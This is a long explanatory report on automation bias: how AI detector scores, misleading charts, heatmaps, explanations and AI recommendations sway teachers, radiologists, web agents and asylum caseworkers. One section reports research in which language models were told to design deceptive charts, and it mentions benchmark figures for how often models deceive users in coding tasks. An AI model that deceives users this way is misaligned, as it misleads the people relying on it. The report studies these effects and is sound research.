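Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested how a score affects readers who can see the whole source. They gave 214 university teachers the same course paper, a middling Chinese essay about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from a fictitious AI detector that put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, four ordinary sentences in the paper also appeared in red, and the report's wording drew attention to them.

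The average marks out of 100 were:

| AI content in the report | No red sentences | Four red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Raising the percentage from 7% to 87% lowered the student's mark by almost 13 points without the red sentences and by 20 with them. At a university with a pass mark of 60, the last group's average mark would be a fail. The red sentences made no significant difference when the report gave 7%, but lowered the mark by another nine points when it gave 87%. The teachers seem to have read the red sentences as evidence for a suspicion they already had.

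The warning changed how teachers rated the paper as well as who they thought had written it. A teacher who believes that software wrote an essay may have reason to give less credit for originality, but ratings of the language and logical structure also fell, although every teacher had read the same text. Between the mildest report and the harshest, language ratings fell from 5.7 to 2.9 out of 7, and ratings of logical structure fell from 4.5 to 2.9. Teachers who saw the harsher reports were also more inclined to demand a revision or ask the student to explain how they had written the paper.

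If an AI detector labels a student's work "AI content: 87%", the label could mean that software wrote 87% of the text, or that there is an 87% chance that software wrote some of it. The probability that the student broke a rule is a different number, which also depends on how often the detector flags honest work and how many students cheat.

In practice the effect may be smaller. The experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and the teachers knew nothing about the student. Only 16 of them had ever used a detection tool. Every teacher saw a report, so part of the gap could come from teachers who felt reassured by the 7% score and gave higher marks. Du and colleagues suggest that teachers mark a paper before they open the detection report. A trial of this approach that included a group with no report would show how much of the distortion in marks it prevents.

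## Charts and visual displays

With a chart, unlike a percentage on a screen, a reader has to judge the value from something drawn, such as the height of a bar or the shade of a region on a map. People make some of these judgements much better than others. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked them, partly by experiment and partly by theory. In their ranking, comparing positions along a common scale, as with dots plotted against the same axis, is easiest. Comparing lengths that start from different places, such as the upper segments of stacked bars, is harder. Comparing areas is harder still, and judging shades of colour is near the bottom.

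Designers, as well as readers, can misjudge area. If one town has twice the population of another and the designer draws it as a circle with twice the radius, the circle has four times the area, and a reader who compares areas will overestimate the difference. Hues have no obvious order, so readers of a rainbow-coloured map need the key to tell whether green means more than purple.

### The lie factor

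Edward Tufte, a statistician known for books on chart design, holds that the proportions in a drawing should match those in the data. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) gives his name for this principle, graphical integrity. Tufte measures departures from it with a ratio called the lie factor:

lie factor = size of the effect in the drawing / size of the effect in the data

A chart's lie factor is the effect shown in the drawing divided by the effect in the data, where each effect is a change divided by the starting value. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. If a satisfaction score rises from 50 to 52, the effect in the data is 4%. On an axis that starts at 48, the first bar is 2 units tall and the second is 4, so the drawing shows a rise of 100% and the lie factor is 100 / 4 = 25.

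For bars, the lie factor simplifies to a / (a − c), where a is the first value and c is where the axis starts. Here that is 50 / 2, or 25. Starting the axis at 40 would reduce it to 5. The second value isn't in the formula, so an axis that starts at 48 exaggerates a rise from 50 to 51 or to 60 by the same factor of 25. The two towns' circles have a lie factor of 3, because a 100% difference in population becomes a 300% difference in area.

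The lie factor measures distortion in the drawing, and a reader who checks the axis labels can still recover the 50 and the 52. A lie factor of 1 is not always desirable. A chart of a patient's temperature that started at 0°C would make a rise from 37°C to 40°C look small, although 40°C is a high fever. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) gives examples where cutting the axis helps and others where it harms, depending on the chart's purpose. The designer needs to know how big a difference matters to the decision, and then choose an axis that makes a difference of that size look big.

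### Inverted axes, uneven scales and chosen dates

An inverted axis puts the larger values at the bottom, so rising numbers produce a falling line. A reader who misses the inversion misreads the direction of the change as well as its size.

Uneven scales are harder to spot. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an axis with evenly spaced marks labelled 10, 20, 40 and 45. On that axis, a rise from 40 to 45 looks as large as a rise from 20 to 40.

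A designer can also mislead with an accurately drawn chart by choosing which years to include. If a company received 100, 80, 60, 66 and 72 complaints in five successive years, a chart of all five shows a fall of 28%, while a chart that starts in the third year shows a rise of 20%. Both charts can have a lie factor of 1. Like a summary that omits a fact, the second gives readers no sign that anything is missing.

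Pandey, Rall and colleagues' *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015) tested four chart designs: cut axes, quantities drawn as areas, stretched or squashed line charts, and inverted axes. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart-software company Infogram, reports that 330 people took part and that the effects were large. Participants answered "how much" questions about charts that exaggerated a message and "what" questions about charts that reversed it. A class commentary of the same title, by cms633, notes that stretching or squashing a line chart distorted judgements most. It suggests that people can imagine a bar chart with its full axis more easily than a line chart with different proportions.

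### Showing uncertainty

An error bar is a line that marks a range of plausible values around an estimate, and a shaded band marks such a range along a line chart. Both can lead readers to treat the edge of the range as a boundary between what will happen and what won't, although its position depends on a choice the designer makes.

Imagine a power company that has to cut electricity to a dry area if the wind is likely to pass 50 mph. The forecast for the next hour is a bell curve centered on 40 mph, with a standard deviation of 8 mph. A band covering the middle 50% of outcomes runs from about 35 to 45 mph and stays below the limit. A band covering the middle 95% runs from about 24 to 56 mph and crosses it. Both bands describe the same forecast, in which the chance of passing 50 mph is about 11%.

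People seem to react to the crossing. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier research on such power cuts in which people acted more cautiously with a 95% band than with a 50% one. The paper also notes that summary displays such as bands can lead people to take a forecast as certain. For example, a reader might read "35 to 45 mph" as the wind speeds at the calmest and windiest moments of the hour.

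The forecast cone on a US hurricane map shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go. It widens because forecasts for later days are less certain, but readers can easily think that the storm itself will grow. Someone who lives just outside the cone may also feel safe, even though the centre leaves the cone about a third of the time and damaging winds can reach far beyond the centre.

A quantile dotplot replaces the range with a set of equally likely outcomes that the reader can count. For a bus due at about 9:10, the plot might have 20 dots spread along a time axis. If three of them fall before 9:05, someone who reaches the stop at 9:05 has a 15% chance of having missed the bus. Fygenson and colleagues consider dotplots an effective way to display uncertainty. However, a reader could mistake the dots for 20 real buses. Also, each dot stands for 5%, so a 2% chance of disaster may not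 get a dot.

None of these displays shows doubts that forecasters can't put into numbers, such as those caused by a lack of weather stations in the area. Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments, with over 900 people in the United States, on charts that showed these doubts alongside the ones forecasters can quantify. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit where the fire risk was high. They saw wind forecasts with a 50% band and decided for each one whether to cut the power. A correct decision earned five cents, cutting the power cost two, and leaving it on when the wind passed 50 mph cost ten. With these amounts, cutting the power earns more on average than leaving it on when the chance of wind above 50 mph is greater than 35%.

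In the first experiment, some charts had a caption that gave the forecasters' confidence as low or high. The low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power when the chance of passing the limit was 25%, but less likely to do so when it was 50% or 75%. The high-confidence caption made little difference at most levels of risk.

Both effects of the low-confidence caption cost participants money on average, because the simulated winds followed the chances in the chart regardless of the caption. Outside an experiment, low confidence can be a good reason to doubt a 25% forecast, but it is a weaker reason to leave the power on at 75%, when a mistake could start a wildfire. Fygenson and colleagues conclude that the caption made people less certain about what the forecast called for. A forecaster who adds such a caption to make people careful may therefore make them less careful when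 the danger is greatest.

The second experiment kept the caption and added an icon that showed the same confidence level through blur, transparency or traffic-light colours. The third dropped the caption and applied these effects to the band itself. Because a blurred band looks wider, the researchers instead surrounded it with a grey fog that was darkest when confidence was low. Most versions worked much like the caption alone, although people associated the colours more with danger than with uncertainty. At lower levels of risk, low confidence shown as fog made people more cautious than the text did, perhaps because a dark edge looks threatening.

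The stakes were a few cents, and in an earlier study experienced grid operators tolerated much less risk than the public did. These effects may carry over to professionals more reliably in direction than in size.

### Models that draw misleading charts

People increasingly ask language models to turn tables into charts, and a dishonest user can ask for a misleading one. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) gave models the data behind a chart, a question about it and the right answer. The models chose from 11 misleading designs and proposed the wrong answer that the chart was meant to suggest. They did not change the data, so a careful reader could still work out the right answer.

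In the human test, 48 people first answered questions about correct charts. One group then saw more correct charts and answered 88.3% of questions correctly, while the other saw misleading charts and answered 71.9% correctly. The charts appeared without a headline or article, either of which could strengthen or correct a false impression.

Misleading designs that the researchers picked at random lowered one chart-reading model's accuracy by 22.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 25.3-point drop when a model chose the designs. Forbidding visual distortion did not lower the deception's success rate in any of the three set-ups tested. However, the researchers told all the chart-making models to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often a model distorts a chart for an honest user.

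### Models that misread charts

Someone who asks a model what a chart shows may rely on the answer and never look closely at the chart. The answer can repeat the chart's distortion but leave out the axis labels that would let a person notice it. In tests by Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues, misleading designs lowered the accuracy of 19 models by an average of 17.2 points on one collection of charts and about 12 points on two others.

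*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on faithful and misleading charts of the same data, without warning them that any chart might be misleading. Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, stretched or squashed charts affected nine, and truncated axes affected seven.

A changed answer isn't always a worse one. A follow-up, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measured how much further from the truth each model moved. The questions had seven ordered answers, such as the steps from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". For each pair of charts, the researchers took the distance between the model's answer and the right one on the misleading chart, then subtracted the same distance on the faithful chart:

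deception score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the faithful chart)

With inverted axes, GPT-4o's answers moved 1.97 steps further from the truth on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's moved only 0.18. Gemini still made some serious mistakes, such as calling a moderate increase a moderate decrease, an error of four steps.

One remedy is to have a model write out the chart's data and axes first, then answer from both that description and the image. Across all the designs, this cut Gemini's deception score by 76%, from 0.099 to 0.024, though the original error was only a tenth of a step. When Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues instead trained a small model on misleading charts, its accuracy rose by 10.5 points on misleading charts but fell by 10.9 on correct ones.

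Misleading charts have more serious consequences when a model acts on what it reads. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han et al., 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 140 office tasks, such as choosing which region should get priority. Each agent opened a dashboard, read a chart and submitted a decision on a form. The researchers ran every task twice, changing only the chart. Agents completed 77.4% of the tasks with faithful charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the misleading charts, but its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 54.3%.

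In 689 cases, an agent completed a task with the faithful chart but failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of these it chose the action that the distortion favoured. A general warning about misleading charts raised the average success of six agents only from 40.8% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues selected charts whose distortion could lead to a specific wrong action, so agents' success rates would fall less on ordinary dashboards. A user who sees only the completed form would have no reason to suspect the chart.

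### Software that looks for misleading charts

Tonglet and colleagues tested whether software could catch misleading charts before they reach a reader. They collected 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading, and labelled 12 kinds of fault. The best model, GPT-4.1, correctly sorted 84.1% of the charts into misleading and sound, compared with the roughly 70% it would have scored by labelling every chart misleading. Naming the exact faults was harder. The best model at this task, OpenAI's o3, succeeded for 58.8% of the misleading charts. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

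GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of the misleading charts but, judging by its other scores, also flagged nearly 40% of the sound ones. If 50 of every 1,000 charts on a news site were misleading, a detector with those rates would flag about 47 of them and about 370 sound charts. Only about one warning in nine would be right, and editors would probably soon ignore them all.

Fixed rules raise fewer false alarms when given the right data. When a program checked the axes of computer-generated charts against such rules, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 52% of the misleading charts. With real images, another program first had to read the axes from the picture, and the checker caught only 20%. The rules therefore work best inside the software that draws the chart, where the exact axis values are available.

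### The GPT-5 launch charts

The most common fault in Tonglet's collection, found in 32% of the charts, was a bar or other mark whose size did not match its label. OpenAI made this mistake in the livestream that launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One chart compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* gives the labels as 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. Another bar, labelled 52.8%, was taller than the one labelled 69.1%, according to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025).

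OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) also reports 74.9%, so the error was in how the chart was drawn. GPT-5's score was 8% higher than o3's in relative terms. If the bars for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were drawn to scale, the height of o3's bar made GPT-5's lead over o3 look like 143%, a lie factor of about 17.

A second chart showed how often the models deceived users in coding tasks. The labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which fits the bars, so the error was in the label. In the first chart the labels were correct, so a viewer who noticed that bars and labels disagreed could not have told which to believe.

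PC Gamer wondered whether GPT-5 had drawn the charts itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed staff tired from working late and said that "human error got in the way". He added that the blog post and the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, were accurate. Viewers could therefore have found the right figures only by checking the slides against another document.

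OpenAI corrected the bars in the first chart and added a note that GPT-5's score of 74.9% came from 477 of the test's 500 tasks. On all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between 71.5%, if it failed the other 23, and 76.1%, if it passed them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, which is within that range, so readers still couldn't tell from the corrected chart which model was ahead.

Published scores can also change after people have read them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, reports that OpenAI changed several results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after posting it on 3 September 2026. Some of the new figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for Anthropic's models.

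## Explanations, and how often people catch a wrong recommendation

Many systems recommend an answer, either alongside a score or chart or in place of one. A reviewer protects people only by rejecting wrong recommendations. To measure how often reviewers do this, researchers deliberately include some wrong recommendations.

### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

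| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

The table doesn't show how much of this the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study had no comparison group of radiologists reading without AI, who might have got some of the 12 images wrong anyway. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The effect in clinics could be smaller or larger as a result, since radiologists who rarely see a wrong suggestion may be less ready for one.

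In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

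Each of those percentages comes from only 30 ratings, so the experts may not really be immune. If they are, it may be because they can check a marked spot by looking at it, as in the Swedish screening trial. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this drop is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary screening.

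*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. According to Sánchez, this group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice.

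The course did not fully protect these doctors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of taking advice.

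### What an explanation contains

If reviewers follow bad advice because they can't check it, an obvious remedy is to show them the reasons for it. Systems commonly do this in four ways.

Feature importance divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. For example, a lender's model might put the risk of default at 40% for people who have both missed a payment and recently changed jobs, and at 10% for everyone else. For an applicant with both, whichever fact SHAP adds first changes nothing and the second adds 30 percentage points, so each gets an average of 15. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would have been 10%, but someone who reads "missed payment: +15 points" might think it would have been 25%. The explanation is correct by SHAP's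 definition, but it doesn't show what the risk would have been without the missed payment, which the applicant probably wants to know.

A heatmap colours the parts of an image, or the words in a text, that most influenced the prediction, but it doesn't show why they mattered. A bright patch over a wrist bone could mean that the model detected a fracture there or found the bone healthy.

An example-based explanation shows a similar past case with either the same prediction or a different one. The reader has to work out which similarities or differences matter.

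When a language model writes a rationale for a recommendation, it produces plausible text, but the reasons it gives may not match the calculation behind the recommendation. The rationale can still be useful. If it mentions an irregular edge in one corner of a scan, a radiologist can look there, even if the model relied on something else.

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Many methods approximate the model's reasons after it has made the prediction. Sánchez notes that a tiny change to the input can alter their explanations, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Some models are simple enough to need no approximation. For example, if a score gives two points for being over 65 and three for a previous fall, the list of points is the whole calculation.

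An explanation can improve decisions even if it does not reflect the model's reasons. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words, which gave no information about the model's reasons, raised it by 7. The random highlights may have made people read more closely, or made the model's answer look better supported.

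### Heatmaps on X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged whether anything was wrong in three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. They judged again after seeing a heatmap, and a third time after seeing the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence figure.

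The researchers chose an AI that had done well in laboratory tests but did badly on these hospital images. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, and in one case it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

| Participants' accuracy | Before AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
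| Injury or disease present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmaps helped very little overall. They made people significantly worse at recognising the examinations that showed a problem, perhaps because someone who had spotted a fracture began to doubt it when the heatmap was brightest elsewhere. The AI's diagnosis helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, students ended up almost 10 points less accurate than before they saw any AI feedback, and qualified radiographers about 4 points less accurate.

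The table probably overstates the benefit of the diagnosis. Participants gave their earlier answers about single images, but their last answer was about the whole examination, after seeing every view. Most also used a phone or home computer, which makes fine fractures hard to see. Their unaided accuracy was low, given that calling every examination normal would have been right for 12 of the 21, or 57%.

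### More detail, more agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether people use advice better when they can see its parts. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person looked at 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high.

A language model, GPT-5.1, gave a verdict based on both the photographs and the technical details. The researchers picked listings so that this verdict was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. Others saw written explanations, and others saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

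| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The first column, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, rose by about five points. But participants did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Those who saw only the overall verdict followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, a gap of 12 points. Those who saw everything followed 77% and 65%, a gap of about 13 points. They agreed with the AI more often, which raised appropriate reliance because the AI was usually right. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

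The benefit therefore depends on how good the AI is. If p is the share of its advice that is right, then

correct decisions = p × (right advice followed) + (1 − p) × (wrong advice rejected)

If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right half the time, showing them everything would raise their accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the AI were right less than about 47% of the time, showing them everything would lower their accuracy.

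Showing the separate verdicts had most of its effect when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, it raised the share of correct advice people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

Participants had no good reason to be reassured when the separate verdicts agreed, because the researchers had made the overall verdict equally accurate with or without agreement. The separate verdicts also came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. In other systems, disagreement between separate verdicts may be a real warning. This experiment can't show whether people would learn to use that warning, since nobody told the participants which of their decisions were right.

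The gain in correct decisions from explanations passed the researchers' preregistered statistical test, but the gain from separate verdicts narrowly failed. Separate verdicts significantly reduced how often people rejected wrong advice, while explanations had no clear effect on this.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

People often do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results, mostly about older kinds of AI.

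Some experiments measure test scores, others measure minutes or errors. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual results and then corrects for small samples. With N people in total, it is approximately

g = (difference in averages / standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

If 20 doctors with AI average 70 points, 20 without it average 62, and the standard deviation is 15, g is about 0.52. A positive g means people working with AI did better than whatever they were compared with.

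| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The second row compares the combination with a harder target. If people score 60 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the two together score 72, the combination does better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

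The second row matters more to an organisation deciding whether to have people review an AI's decisions. But an average may count a trivial error and a fatal one equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they catch the worst errors.

The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, since whichever did better alone in an experiment, the person or the AI, may have done so partly by luck. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the figure to −0.20. The figure of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when disappointing results go unpublished.

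The results also vary a great deal. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was about 93% for the first comparison and 94% for the second, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular hospital or office. Results differ even among trials of doctors using the same model, GPT-4. The trial described at the start of this report found no clear benefit, but a later trial of patient-care tasks found a modest one, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

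Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it was better than they were at the task. Combinations of people and AI also did better, on both comparisons, when the two handled different parts of the work.

People also gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. Guo and colleagues note that the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant improvement from explanations. The newer result could be due to other differences between the experiments, and the researchers tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests. Even if explanations do raise performance, they may do so by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, as they did with the used cars.

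AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see a recommendation can reduce its influence. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

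When a question has only two possible answers and the clinician and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Each time clinicians keep their own answer in a disagreement, they get one more case right than the AI if they are correct and one fewer if they are wrong. So, as long as they never change an answer the AI agrees with, they are more accurate than the AI only if they are right in more than half of the disagreements where they keep their own answer. Similarly, they are more accurate than they would be unaided only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements where they switch to its answer. Campagner and colleagues prove that clinicians using the AI are more accurate than either the AI or the clinicians alone exactly when both conditions hold.

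The last two columns of this table come from the paper's counts of individual decisions. The first covers cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the second covers cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept their right answer | Switched to the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
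| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Clinicians with AI beat both clinicians alone and AI alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

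The counts suggest that clinicians instead rejected correct advice too often. In those four studies, they kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they did not defer to it much. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer at most 41% of the time. This stubbornness does more harm when the AI is stronger, because the AI is then right in more of their disagreements.

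Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect good answers but also entrench bad ones. We can't tell from the seven studies, because none of their comparisons included clinicians who saw the advice first. Five of the seven also used a simulated AI. Judging first is not enough on its own, since the students in the X-ray study did so and still lost almost 10 points when the AI was wrong.

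### Forced reflection, and tests based on decisions

Judging first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its advice. Other designs make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Mishra and colleagues note that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort, which could be a serious drawback for a reviewer with a long queue.

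Time to think may not help someone who can't check the answer, such as an amateur judging a car's value from photographs. In the used-car experiment, every participant had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, yet all four groups accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested other remedies, including showing the probability of each possible output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography study tested none of these. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a planned randomised trial of whether prompts, including one about a language model's baseline accuracy, make doctors less likely to accept the model's errors.

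Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they improve decisions, rather than by whether people like them or can predict the model's output. They propose starting with how well people decide without an explanation. If people already use most of the relevant information, an explanation can add little.

In a reanalysis of two older experiments, explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they did poorly on their own. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations there contained little information that people were not already using, and they changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in either direction.

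Overall accuracy is an incomplete measure here too. By that measure, the explanations in the used-car experiment would be a success, although they did not help people recognise bad advice.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, object that all of this treats the reviewer's job as accepting or rejecting an answer. They studied doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, where the best treatment may be unknown at the time. Their prototypes offered separate pieces of information, such as what was unusual about the patient and what other doctors had done in similar cases. Twenty-five doctors thought aloud as they worked, and these cues led them to consider alternatives and resolve contradictions in the case.

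This approach could help most with difficult cases, where doctors want support and a single recommendation is hard to check. It is also harder to evaluate, because a doctor who considers more options doesn't necessarily choose a better one. The sessions showed how doctors used the information in their reasoning, but not whether their patients would have done better.

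## Two uses in government: asylum interviews and military targets

Researchers who plant errors in a test can count how many a reviewer catches. An official who decides an asylum claim or approves a military target has no list of known errors to check against, and may learn of a mistake months later from a judge or a news report, or never. People's protection depends on whether someone can trace what the official was shown back to the source record in time to prevent harm.

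### From an interview to a summary

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has summarised these transcripts for the caseworkers who decide the claims. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group. The group, a British digital rights organisation, wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

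Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants can ask the Home Office to correct the transcript of their interview but never see the AI summary. Suppose a woman says that the police came to her sister's house a week after she fled, and the transcript records this on page 31. If the summary leaves it out, only a caseworker who reads page 31 can notice.

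One such detail can decide a claim. The caseworker first asks whether the claimant has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether the claimant really fears it, then whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant goes back. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion the organisation commissioned, stresses that the caseworker must weigh every material fact in answering these questions.

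### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two offices over two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the AI tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without it in each phase. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Caseworkers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available. The evaluation does not describe any random assignment, so some of the difference could come from faster readers or simpler cases.

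Twenty-six caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics often quote the finding that 23%, or six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only six caseworkers answered the survey after the second phase, and the evaluators left their answers out.

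The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left this out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the omission was why they saved little time. A caseworker who doubted one sentence had to search up to 50 pages for its source. At about the same time, the Home Office was testing a second tool, which searches official information about claimants' countries. Its users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

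Page references would make a false statement much easier to catch. They would help less with an omission, because a summary that leaves out the police visit has no sentence about it to attach a reference to.

### Why the pilot says little about bad summaries

Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

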